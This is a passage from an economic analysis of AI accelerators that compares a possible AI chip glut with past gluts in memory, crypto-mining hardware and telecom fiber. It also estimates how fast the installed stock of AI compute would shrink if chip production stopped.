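### The memory slump of 2022–2023

Micron estimated in its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) that PC sales fell by almost a fifth in 2022 and smartphone sales by about a tenth. Customers who had stockpiled memory also stopped buying. World chip sales fell only 8.2% in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024), but Micron's revenue fell by half in its 2023 financial year. The table combines Micron's results from four announcements, including *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30%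 in both DRAM and NAND* (2023) and the annual results in Micron (2023).

| Quarter | Micron's revenue | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2022 | $8.64 billion | $3.84 billion |
| June–August 2022 | $6.64 billion | $3.78 billion |
| September–November 2022 | $4.1 billion | $0.94 billion |
| December 2022–February 2023 | $3.69 billion | $0.34 billion |
| March–May 2023 | $3.75 billion | $0.02 billion |
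| June–August 2023 | $4.01 billion | $0.25 billion |

Micron's DRAM prices fell a little over 20% in the autumn quarter and about 20% in the next, a total of nearly 40% in six months. NAND prices fell slightly more.

Micron quickly cut capital spending from $12 billion to about $7 billion a year, and spending on production equipment by more than half. It also put fewer wafers into production, about 20% fewer by December 2022, 25% fewer by March 2023 and nearly 30% fewer by June. Wafers take months to process, so Micron expected the first cut to have its full effect on supply only from the quarter beginning in March. Meanwhile, it spent more on construction because it was planning capacity for later in the decade.

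Micron's unsold chips piled up until it held about 235 days' worth. It wrote down their value by $1.4 billion in one quarter and expected to write down another $500 million in the next. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) attribute the first write-down to expected selling prices below cost, not to obsolescence. The chips were as useful as before, and Micron could still sell them.

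Micron reported an operating loss of about $2.1 billion that quarter, but its operations still brought in $343 million in cash. It ran short of cash because it spent $2.2 billion on plant and equipment, and it added $5.3 billion of debt over two quarters. A company with worse credit might have had to close factories that were still worth running.

Industry-wide sales of chipmaking equipment fell only 1.3% in 2023, to $106.3 billion, because purchases in China rose 29% (SEMI, 2024). Sales in the rest of the world fell about 12%. Buyers who want capacity for reasons other than current demand can sustain equipment sales through a slump. Within memory, SEMI forecast a 49% drop in NAND equipment sales for 2023 and almost no change for DRAM.

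TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025) reports that memory inventory stood at 31 weeks in early 2023, conditions were normal by 2024, and there was a major DRAM shortage by November 2025. The industry went from a severe glut to a shortage in less than three years, about the time it takes to build and fill a new fab.

### Factories that companies idled, converted or sold

Companies idled many memory fabs in an earlier slump, but only after a long and expensive struggle. DRAM makers had expanded in 2006 because they expected the release of Windows Vista to boost demand. It didn't, and by the second quarter of 2007 most were losing money. Samsung still produced 31% more DRAM that quarter than a year earlier. Its rivals kept expanding too, each hoping the others would give up first.

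The price of one common DRAM chip fell from $2.29 to 58 cents during 2008, and another chip sold for less than the cost of its materials. Several companies announced production cuts that September, more than a year after most of the industry began losing money.

In March 2009, about a third of the capacity at ten chipmakers listed by Lee stood idle. Micron was using all of its capacity and Samsung 89%, but two Taiwanese companies, Powerchip and ProMOS, were using only 23% and 15%. The Taiwanese companies had borrowed heavily and relied on foreign partners for technology and sales, and some of those partners stopped buying from them to keep their own plants busy. How much capacity a company used therefore depended on its access to money and customers as well as the cost of running its fabs.

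Some companies went bankrupt, including Germany's Qimonda in January 2009. Japan's Elpida survived on public money and bank loans until 2012. Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in 2013, so that capacity took more than four years after the crash to change owners.

Converting a fab can be much faster. Samsung had designed its memory plants to switch between products, and when DRAM prices plunged in September 2005, it moved some production to NAND. This contributed to the DRAM shortage of 2006, which encouraged the expansion that ended badly. Samsung could have switched again in 2007, but it chose to defend its share of the DRAM market.

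Older fabs can also be used to make older kinds of chips. SurplusGlobal, a dealer in used equipment, cites an estimate that about 400 working fabs use 150- or 200-millimeter wafers. DRAM makers had rushed to replace 200-millimeter wafers with 300-millimeter ones in the 2000s.

### The market for used chip-making tools

Companies can also sell a fab's tools separately, but the market is small. Used equipment sales have historically been about 5–10% of new equipment sales, according to Namdar and Saénz. Of the 7,927 listings they collected from nine sellers, only 177 were for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers and are among the most expensive tools in a fab.

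Standard tools for cutting, packaging and testing chips resell best. Tools customized for the newest chips almost never appear on the market, because they must fit the steps before and after them on the production line and their owners worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors. One executive told Namdar and Saénz that large companies such as TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, typically don't buy used tools for production. The researchers interviewed only seven executives, but their findings agree with the bankruptcy data, in which customization reduced recovery rates more than anything else did.

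Used tools can nevertheless gain value as they age. Their prices doubled during the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some rose fivefold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments*. A buyer could get a used tool within a month, while a new one took a year or more. Applied Materials' *A Letter from Ali Salehpour* describes an earlier shortage in which prices for the company's used tools rose at least fourfold after 2015. In both cases, manufacturers wanted old tools to make older types of chips that were in strong demand. Like today's prices for old accelerators, these figures are of little use for estimating what a seller would get in a slump.

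### What carries over to AI

AI chip suppliers could probably cut output about as quickly as Micron did. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so it has no fabs of its own to keep running. But advanced wafers take 14–20 weeks to process, so chips already in production would keep arriving for months after customers stopped ordering.

Memory makers would find it easiest to switch products. Those that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast form of DRAM used in accelerators, could return to ordinary DRAM, which would spread the slump to other memory. HBM takes up more wafers than ordinary DRAM, according to an analyst quoted in tportal's *U ovu industriju ulažu se bilijuni, ali svi strahuju od istog scenarija*, so each converted line would add a lot of ordinary memory to the market. Demand for ordinary DRAM would also be falling, because an AI server uses eight to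 ten times as much of it as a traditional server, Fortune (2026) estimates.

The fabs that make AI processors could switch to chips for phones and PCs, but phone and PC makers may not buy enough to keep them busy. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that the expensive technology in AI processors has little use elsewhere and that few other buyers want to pay for it. The newest fabs stayed busy in 2001 because they made the chips that customers still wanted, but in an AI slump they could be among the worst affected. Packaging plants, which join the processor to its memory, may face the same problem where they have bought equipment specifically for AI chips.

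Production cuts would not remove any accelerators from use. Even if chipmakers cut output by almost 30%, as Micron did, the stock of AI computing would probably keep growing, though more slowly.

Accelerators already in use are also less likely to stand idle than memory fabs were in 2009. The DRAM chip that fell to 58 cents had lost 75% of its price. The same percentage fall from October's level would cut the H100's rent to about 69 cents an hour, still well above its running cost. Production stopped being worthwhile sooner for DRAM makers because every new chip uses up materials.

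A new memory glut could already be developing. World memory sales were $92.3 billion in 2023, according to SemiMedia. The forecast for 2026 in The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity* is $803.9 billion, almost nine times as much. The newspaper expects little new capacity before the second half of 2027. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, and Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warn that the plants now being planned could open into an oversupplied market. IDC, however, expects some kinds of memory to remain scarce beyond 2027. The outcome depends mostly on AI demand, which has been very hard to forecast.

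AI chips have far fewer buyers than memory does. Micron sells memory to makers of PCs, phones, servers and cars, and its sales to carmakers grew about 5% in a quarter when its total revenue fell 53%. A handful of companies buy a large share of all accelerators. If two of them halved their orders, other buyers could not easily replace them, so sales could fall faster than in past slumps. Long contracts would slow the fall. tportal reports that many large buyers have signed multi-year deals for memory, often with payment in advance and guaranteed minimum prices.

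New accelerators also compete with old ones. Few people rent out the memory in their old PCs, but a company that needs computing for AI can rent an older H100 instead of buying a new chip. In a slump, idle accelerators would rent cheaply, so sales of new ones could fall by more than demand for AI.

Recovery from a slump caused by AI might also take longer, because chipmakers would need some other source of growth. AI itself created huge new demand for memory just as the 2022–2023 slump was ending.

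## Crypto-mining chips and telecoms fiber after their booms

Chipmakers can cut production when demand falls, but their customers still own the equipment they have already bought. Cryptocurrency miners and telecoms companies were both left with equipment when their booms ended. The graphics cards that mined Ethereum could also run games, while bitcoin chips could only mine. Much of the telecoms fiber sat unused until internet traffic grew enough to need it.

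Mining is how some cryptocurrencies record transactions. Computers race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. Ethereum's puzzle needed a lot of fast memory, which suited ordinary graphics cards. Bitcoin's favors application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for a single calculation.

### Nvidia's unsold cards in 2018

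Miners bought so many of Nvidia's gaming cards in 2017 that their purchases became a significant source of the company's growth. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, charged Nvidia with failing to disclose this to investors.

That demand disappeared in 2018. Huang told analysts in November that Nvidia had started the quarter with too many cards at retailers and distributors after the "crypto hangover". He had expected lower prices to attract more buyers, according to Tech Monitor, but gaming revenue fell short. Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reports that Nvidia suspended production of some parts. The company told investors that the glut would clear in one or two quarters (SiliconANGLE, 2018).

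Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46% from the previous quarter, to $954 million, in the quarter that ended in January 2019. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* reports inventory of $1.57 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $128 million in charges for surplus memory, boards and other parts. The company's outstanding commitments to buy more inventory fell 42% in three months. Mining was only part of the cause, because Nvidia also shipped fewer chips for game consoles, and NVIDIA (2019) blamed weaker markets as well as leftover mining stock.

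These figures are for new cards. Miners were probably selling used ones at the same time, but reliable second-hand prices from 2018 are hard to find. The next glut is much better documented.

### The day Ethereum stopped mining

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, in a change called the Merge. About 20 million GPUs had been mining it, according to *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. The table combines average eBay prices from that article with earlier ones from *GPU Prices Drop Along With Crypto* and later ones from *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), all published by Tom's Hardware.

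| Used card | Late December 2021 | August 2022 | September 1–14, 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | $2,829 | $957 | $897 | $817 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | $1,804 | $665 | $609 | $588 |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | – | $463 | $430 | $397 |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | – | $276 | $218 | $165 |

The RTX 3080 lost 66% of its price in the nine months before the Merge and only another 3% in the four months after it. Ethereum's developers had announced the change long in advance, cryptocurrency prices had already fallen, and Nvidia was about to release faster cards. Buyers had therefore already taken most of the bad news into account.

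Gamers then helped to support the price. People bought about 29 RTX 3080s a day on eBay just before the Merge and 49 a day in January, at nearly the same price. A used card still sold for 84% of the $699 price of a new one, but a miner who had paid $1,804 at the end of 2021 could recover only a third of that. The RX 5700 XT, an older card, lost 40% of its value between August and January, perhaps because it lacked the ray-tracing features that some gamers wanted.

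### Where Ethereum's mining power went

Some miners switched to other currencies. Beforehand, analysts at Hashrate Index estimated that these could absorb only about 15% of Ethereum's mining power, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are migrating to Ethereum Classic*. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) found in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* that at least 41% had moved to other currencies at the peak. Each currency uses a different puzzle, so they used benchmarks of 12 graphics cards to convert all the mining power into Ethereum's units, choosing the conversion that gave the lowest total.

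It didn't stay, because the other currencies paid out roughly the same number of coins however many miners joined, so each miner earned much less. Within a day, even the newest cards lost money mining Ethereum Classic, the most popular alternative, with electricity at under 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*. Haig reports in *More Than 80% of Ethereum Miners Pull the Plug After Merge* that about eight in ten Ethereum miners seemed to be offline two weeks after the Merge. After more than five months, at least 12% of the old mining power was still working on other currencies, although income per unit of computing was 87.7% lower than before the Merge. That share was roughly in line with the 15% forecast, which had been badly wrong about the first day.

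Some of the remaining miners were betting that their coins would rise in value, and others used the heat from their cards at home. Kiffer and colleagues also found miners who kept mining out of personal conviction. A stock of hardware with many small owners may therefore shrink more slowly than it would if they responded only to profit.

Much less is known about what happened to the cards after they stopped mining. About 38,000 recent graphics cards sold on eBay in December and January combined, equal to 0.2% of the 20 million, so most of them weren't sold there in those months. Many may never have been sold at all, since some people mined on their gaming PCs.

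The electricity and floor space found new users quickly. Bitcoin's total computing power rose about 20% in the weeks after the Merge, partly because bitcoin miners moved into sites that Ethereum miners had left. DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) estimates that this canceled out much of the energy saving. Ethereum mining had used about half as much power as bitcoin mining, and about three-quarters of it stopped. If bitcoin's power use rose 20%, the net saving was

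*(0.75 × 50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 35%*

of what Ethereum mining had used. But this blames the Merge for all of bitcoin's growth. Ethan Vera of Luxor, a mining services company, attributed only about 4% of bitcoin's computing power to the move, and cooler weather was also letting miners run more of their machines. On Vera's figure, the saving would be about two-thirds.

### Bitcoin machines in 2022

Unlike graphics cards, bitcoin ASICs could not be resold to gamers. The bitcoin price fell 65% in 2022, according to Hashrate Index, and machine prices fell further. In *Hashrate Index 2022 Year In Review*, Harper, Mellerud and colleagues (2023) give machine prices per terahash, the capacity to make a trillion guesses per second at bitcoin's mining puzzle. The price of the newest generation they track fell 85%, from $101.04 to $14.88, and prices of older generations fell 82–87%.

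Each machine's income fell by more than the coin price because the network kept growing. Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of new coins per batch of transactions, and all the machines share them. With the price down 65% and 41% more computing power on the network, income per machine should have fallen to

*0.35 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 25%*

of its earlier level. The actual fall was about 76%.

Profit fell even further. A machine with 100 terahashes of capacity earned about $24.70 a day at the start of 2022 and $6.00 at the end. With electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it cost about $4.40 a day to run throughout. Its daily margin therefore fell 92%, from $20.30 to $1.60, while its resale price fell from about $10,100 to $1,490.

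The comparison with AI chips is worrying for lenders. At the start of 2022, electricity took about 18% of this bitcoin machine's income. For an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run, the share is similar, at 15%. If its rent also fell 76%, the H100 would still be worth running, but its margin would shrink by 89%, and its resale price could fall about as far as the bitcoin machines' did.

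Bitcoin's computing power grew during the slump because machines that miners had ordered in 2021 kept arriving, as Galaxy explains. AI companies also order well ahead, so their stock of chips could keep growing even if demand falls. The comparison is imperfect because bitcoin's payout doesn't increase when mining gets cheaper, whereas customers may buy more AI when its price falls.

### What lenders could recover

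Miners had borrowed against their machines, so their income and the value of their collateral fell together. Core Scientific, one of the largest miners, filed for bankruptcy at the end of 2022. CryptoPotato reports that Greenidge struggled to repay high-interest debt secured on its machines, and that Iris Energy had to cut its mining capacity because of similar loans.

Mining machines held as loan collateral could bring in little when sold. Argo Blockchain owed one lender $84 million, mostly secured on machines, and planned in October to sell 3,400 machines for nearly $7 million. At that price, about $2,000 each, it would have needed to sell around 41,000 to repay the loan.

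There seems to be no reliable total for what lenders recovered, but machine prices give a rough idea. A lender who advanced 60% of a new machine's price in January 2022, received no repayments and sold the machine that December would have recovered about 25 cents per dollar lent, before selling costs. Lenders would have recovered more on earlier loans that miners had partly repaid. Other miners, who were potential buyers of the machines, were also short of money, as liquidation theory predicts.

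### Old machines and cheap power

The Antminer S9, a bitcoin machine that was already old by 2022, earned $175 per megawatt-hour of electricity in late 2021 and $28 a year later. The average US industrial customer paid $93 per megawatt-hour, and Harper and colleagues estimate that miners paid about $50–60 on average. The S9 was then unprofitable in most mining centers but still profitable wherever power cost less than $28 per megawatt-hour.

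This encourages owners to move old machines instead of scrapping them. Coinspeaker's *Prices of Bitcoin ASIC Miners Drop to Multi-Year Lows* mentions BitRiver, a Russian company with low electricity costs, as a buyer during the slump. A survey in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) found that some miners used machines that needed more than twice the average electricity per calculation, most plausibly because their power was very cheap.

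The same survey asked miners what would happen to machines they were about to retire. They expected to sell, repurpose or recycle 86.9% of them, measured by computing power. The share that would keep mining could be lower, because recycling can destroy a machine. Only 29 miners answered, and they had some reason to play down how much they threw away.

Other owners switched their machines off and waited. *Pricing ASICs for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) explains why a machine that currently loses money can still be worth keeping. It treats the machine as a series of options. At any moment the owner can pay for electricity and receive a share of the coins, or do neither. Suppose electricity costs $5 a day and daily income is equally likely to be $8 or $2. Running the machine every day makes nothing on average, but running it only on $8 days makes an average of $1.50 a day over all days.

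Vera said that space that became available after the Merge let miners plug in machines they had previously unplugged. The capacity that disappears from a network in a slump may therefore be in storage, ready to be used again.

As newer machines become more efficient, idle older ones gradually become less likely to return to use. Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that the bitcoin network's electricity use per calculation fell by about 60% between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024. Total computing power rose more than fivefold over the same period, although China banned mining in 2021. The ban slowed the network's growth that year, but computing power still ended the year about 18% higher. Owners could move their machines abroad, and new machines kept arriving elsewhere.

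### Fiber that waited for traffic

US telecoms companies spent over $100 billion on fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was only doubling every year. Over four years, tenfold annual growth would multiply traffic by 10,000, while yearly doubling multiplies it by 16.

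Several companies went bankrupt when the telecoms boom ended. Shares in Level 3, which had been spending about $110 million a week on its network, fell 95%. Much of the fiber then sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other new uses helped fill it in the early 2010s.

Commentators often say that 85–95% of the fiber was "dark", or unused, after the crash. Without the original count, such figures should be treated with caution because they can measure different things. One might cover strands with no equipment attached, and another the unused capacity of strands already in service. Some of the dark fiber was also planned, since companies had good reason to lay more than they needed at first when digging was expensive and extra strands were cheap.

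The share of fiber in use is also a poor guide to how long a glut will last. If only 5% of the strands had been in use and each strand's capacity had stayed the same, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the rest in a little over four years. Filling them took much longer, partly because better equipment at the ends of the cables let each strand carry more. Better software could similarly prolong a glut of AI chips by letting each chip do more work, unless lower prices increased demand enough to offset the gain.

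The prices buyers paid for the unused fiber are harder to establish. The 95% fall in Level 3's share price is an unreliable guide because share prices also reflect debt and expected profits. A company's shares can become almost worthless even if its cables would still sell for a substantial sum.

Fiber could sit unused in the ground and lose little of its usefulness. Much of the original cost went on digging and on the ducts that hold the cables, and those ducts last for decades. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that replacing the fiber inside existing ducts is relatively cheap.

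### How miners moved into AI

CoreWeave is the best-known former miner. It started in 2017 and mined cryptocurrency with fewer than two dozen employees until it turned to cloud computing in 2019. It may have reused some of its mining chips at first, but they can't explain its later growth. Nvidia didn't launch the A100 until May 2020, so the A100s, H100s and GB200s that CoreWeave rents out today can't be left over from its mining days. It bought them with money from investors and lenders.

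Kiffer and colleagues write that Hut 8 and HIVE moved GPUs from Ethereum mining to AI and scientific computing after the Merge, and that both companies were reporting large losses. Both also mined bitcoin during its slump, so the losses don't show that the reuse failed.

Most mining cards had too little memory for the largest AI models. An RTX 3080 typically has 10 gigabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 14 of them, and the links between them would be slow. The cards could still run small models or process images.

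Bitcoin ASICs can't run AI workloads, so bitcoin miners who move into AI can bring only their sites, power and staff. Those can be valuable. Hut 8, for example, bid $140 million for Poolin's Texas sites. The buildings usually need better cooling and networks before they can house AI chips, but they already have grid connections.

Using AI hardware to mine cryptocurrency looks much less promising than the reverse, though one expert suggested to Transformer that an abandoned AI data center could be used this way. Ethereum was the main currency people mined with GPUs until the Merge. Just after it, most GPUs earned less than 50 cents a day from mining, while an H100 costs nearly $10 a day to run.

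### Would AI chips leave less behind than fiber?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that an AI bust would leave society with less than earlier busts did. In the railroad, electricity and telecoms booms, many investors lost their money, but the tracks, power plants and cables lasted for decades. The owners also couldn't capture most of the benefits. A railroad charged for carrying grain, for example, but the farmer kept the gains from reaching a larger market.

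Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, expects AI to differ in both respects. He gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, so two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" if a bust came in 2027. Newcomers couldn't build a competitive business on cheap used chips, and only the hyperscalers could afford to keep buying new ones. He also thinks the hyperscalers can keep more of the benefits, because they charge by use, sell competing products and can see which applications succeed.

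The estimated lifespan of one to three years is too short, judging by the replacement records and by the A100s that still rent at a profit after six years. The mining busts also show that a chip can remain useful after losing most of its market value. In 2022, Bitcoin mining machines lost 85% of their value while the network's computing power grew.

Kshirsagar's better argument is that old chips would have to compete with new ones. Suppose one GPU in an NVL72 rack does the work of four H100s. The four H100s cost about $1.60 an hour to run. The newer GPU costs 30 cents an hour to run, but about $2.10 once its price and its share of the building are spread over four years. A newcomer who got H100s for free could therefore undercut a company buying new racks at full price, though not by much.

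That newcomer would struggle against a company that had already paid for its racks and would keep running them at any rent above 30 cents. But if a bust pushed rents that low, some owners of newer racks would probably fail too, and newcomers could buy those racks instead. Kshirsagar's conclusion depends on the hyperscalers keeping nearly all the good chips. They might, since they have far more cash than the neoclouds, but the short life of chips alone wouldn't ensure it.

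His description of closed coalitions between AI developers and hyperscalers also looks dated. OpenAI has agreed to use Amazon's chips as well as Microsoft's data centers, and Anthropic has rented computing from SpaceX. The hyperscalers might still capture much of the benefit, but their customers have more alternatives than he suggests.

Kshirsagar himself raises the counterargument that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be the lasting benefit of this boom. They would be more useful with cheap chips to run them. The *DumpsterCluster* trial suggests that such models and chips could work well together, at least where electricity is cheap.

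Data center sites are the closest match to telecoms ducts, but Kshirsagar says little about them in the comparison. The economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer that remote AI data centers would be hard to reuse, partly because they are far from users. Distance matters less if the new use is also AI. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, roughly a tenth of the time ChatGPT takes to start answering.

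Kshirsagar is more convincing about time. Fiber could sit unused for ten years and then carry video with new equipment at each end. An H100 stored until 2036 might still switch on, but if chips kept improving, it would probably cost more to run than its work was worth. Graphics cards avoided a long wait because gamers wanted them immediately, and AI chips have no comparable group of buyers outside AI. If demand took as long to recover as it did for fiber, the buildings and grid connections would probably be reused, but most of the chips would never earn much again.

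## How fast the installed stock would shrink if production stopped

If accelerator production stopped everywhere, an H100 stored for ten years would not become obsolete, and the world's AI computing power would decline only as chips wore out. The decline would probably take years to become noticeable, because most of that computing power comes from chips less than two years old.

### How large the stock is

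By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold accelerators with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

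The total was probably around 31 million by mid-2026, based on an estimate of about 12 million for mid-2025 and the 2.6-fold growth over the following year given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that pace continued, the total would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

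Chipmakers don't publish full counts, so these figures are indirect estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it between chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive provided a partial check by saying that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count is about 15% too low.

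In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The database also omits some smaller product lines, such as Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips.

The estimate also depends on the unit, because an H100-equivalent measures only peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI instead estimated how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once, and found that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity but only 50% of the arithmetic. These figures are theoretical, and in a test with one large model a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Still, they suggest that the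 newest chips do an even larger share of the useful work than their share of H100-equivalents would indicate.

### Chips sold and chips running

Cumulative sales overstate the number of chips in use. Chip designers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build the server, ship it and connect it in a data center. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

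If chips typically start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025. With a lag of two quarters, the figure was about 12 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract failed or retired chips from the sales total, but it expects them to make little difference because sales were much smaller in earlier years.

If production stopped, working capacity would therefore rise at first. At the end of 2025, installing everything already sold would have raised it by 25% with the shorter lag, or 67% with the longer one, if owners had enough power and space. Chips still in the factories would add more if chipmakers were allowed to finish them.

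### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter of all capacity sold since 2022, and TPUs made up about three-quarters of its share (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*). The US hosts 72% of the capacity sold since 2022, and China hosts about 10%.

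The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

The companies that own the chips often aren't the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The table, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), shows how much computing the five largest AI developers used in December 2025.

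| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The DeepMind and Meta figures are less certain because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips between uses.

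Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the lag was one quarter, 16 million were running, so the five used 38% of them. The rest served smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and other uses.

### How much capacity a halt would remove

Suppose the computing power added each year has long been 2.5 times the amount added the year before, and every chip works for exactly six years. If the latest year added 100 units, the year before added 40, and the four years before that added 16, 6.4, 2.6 and 1. The installed stock is then 166 units, and 60% of it is less than a year old.

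After a halt, the oldest chips drop out first. The first three years remove 1, 2.6 and 6.4 units, or 6% of the total. By the end of the fourth year 16% has gone, and by the end of the fifth 40%. The sixth year removes the remaining 60%. In general, if additions grow by a factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, then

*share lost after t years = (gᵗ − 1) ÷ (gᴸ − 1).*

The next table shows the share of capacity lost since the halt for this case, for a three-year life (the lower end of the range that Epoch AI considers typical), and for constant yearly losses of 0.5% and 9%.

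| Years after the halt | Six-year life | Three-year life | 0.5% lost each year | 9% lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2 | 2% | 36% | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 100% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 2.5% | 38% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 43% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 61% |

Assuming a fixed life makes the result depend heavily on how fast sales grew before the halt. If additions had only doubled each year, the stock would be older, and a six-year life would remove 11% of it after three years instead of 6%. The assumption also produces the artificially sudden collapse in the sixth year.

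Actual sales grew faster than 2.5-fold in 2023, which makes the stock even younger. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the mid-2026 total. With steady 2.5-fold growth, chips of that age would be about 10% of the total, so the losses in the first few years would be smaller than the table shows. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which only began shipping in late 2024, made up roughly 40% of the capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

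If the yearly loss rate is constant, a new chip is as likely to fail as an old one, so past growth doesn't affect how fast the stock shrinks. At 0.5% a year, which is close to the replacement rates on the Delta cluster, losing half the capacity would take well over a century. At 9%, it would take about seven years. The 9% rate comes from interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training, so it is probably too high for hardware failures alone. It could be more realistic if owners also lost chips because they ran out of power supplies, cooling parts or other components.

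Failure rates probably rise with age, as they did on Titan. If chips failed at 1% a year until they were three years old and at 10% a year after that, a halt starting from the same young stock would remove about 12% of capacity in three years, 36% in six, and half in a little over eight. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how a halt could have little effect at first and a large one later.

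If production stopped, developers would probably train on each chip for longer. For leading chips since the V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. Without better chips to move to, developers would keep using the old ones for as long as they could repair them.

If production held level at 100 units a year instead of stopping, the stock in the example would grow from 166 units to 600 over the next six years, even if every chip left the stock at age six.

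### Progress without more chips

AI models could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, partly because developers find methods that let them train a more capable model with the same computing power or run an existing one with less. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this drop, because AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI.

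Better methods can easily outweigh gradual wear. If the stock lost 9% a year but developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, they could do 82% more after one year than at the start (0.91 × 2 = 1.82). In the six-year example, the same rate of improvement would let them do about 19 times as much after five years, just before the last and largest group of chips failed.

Developers could also make progress by moving chips to research from other work. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If all five developers did the same, they used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training. The 16 million running worldwide could therefore support about five times as much research. OpenAI has recently quadrupled its computing power each year, and at that pace a fivefold increase would take about 14 months.

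In practice, developers would get only part of that. They earn revenue from inference, and other owners would want to be paid for giving up their chips. Some chips also lack the fast links needed for large training runs. But in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and many experiments can run on smaller groups of chips.

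Some critics of a halt argue that better methods will eventually let a single machine do what now takes a data center. If so, stopping production would only delay progress, because a few surviving chips would be enough. The usual reply is that shrinking a known method is much easier than discovering it. Researchers may need large models and many failed experiments to find out what works, even if someone could later repeat the result with much less computing power. How much a halt would slow AI down therefore depends largely on how much computing power it takes to find better methods.

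### What the AI Futures Model predicts

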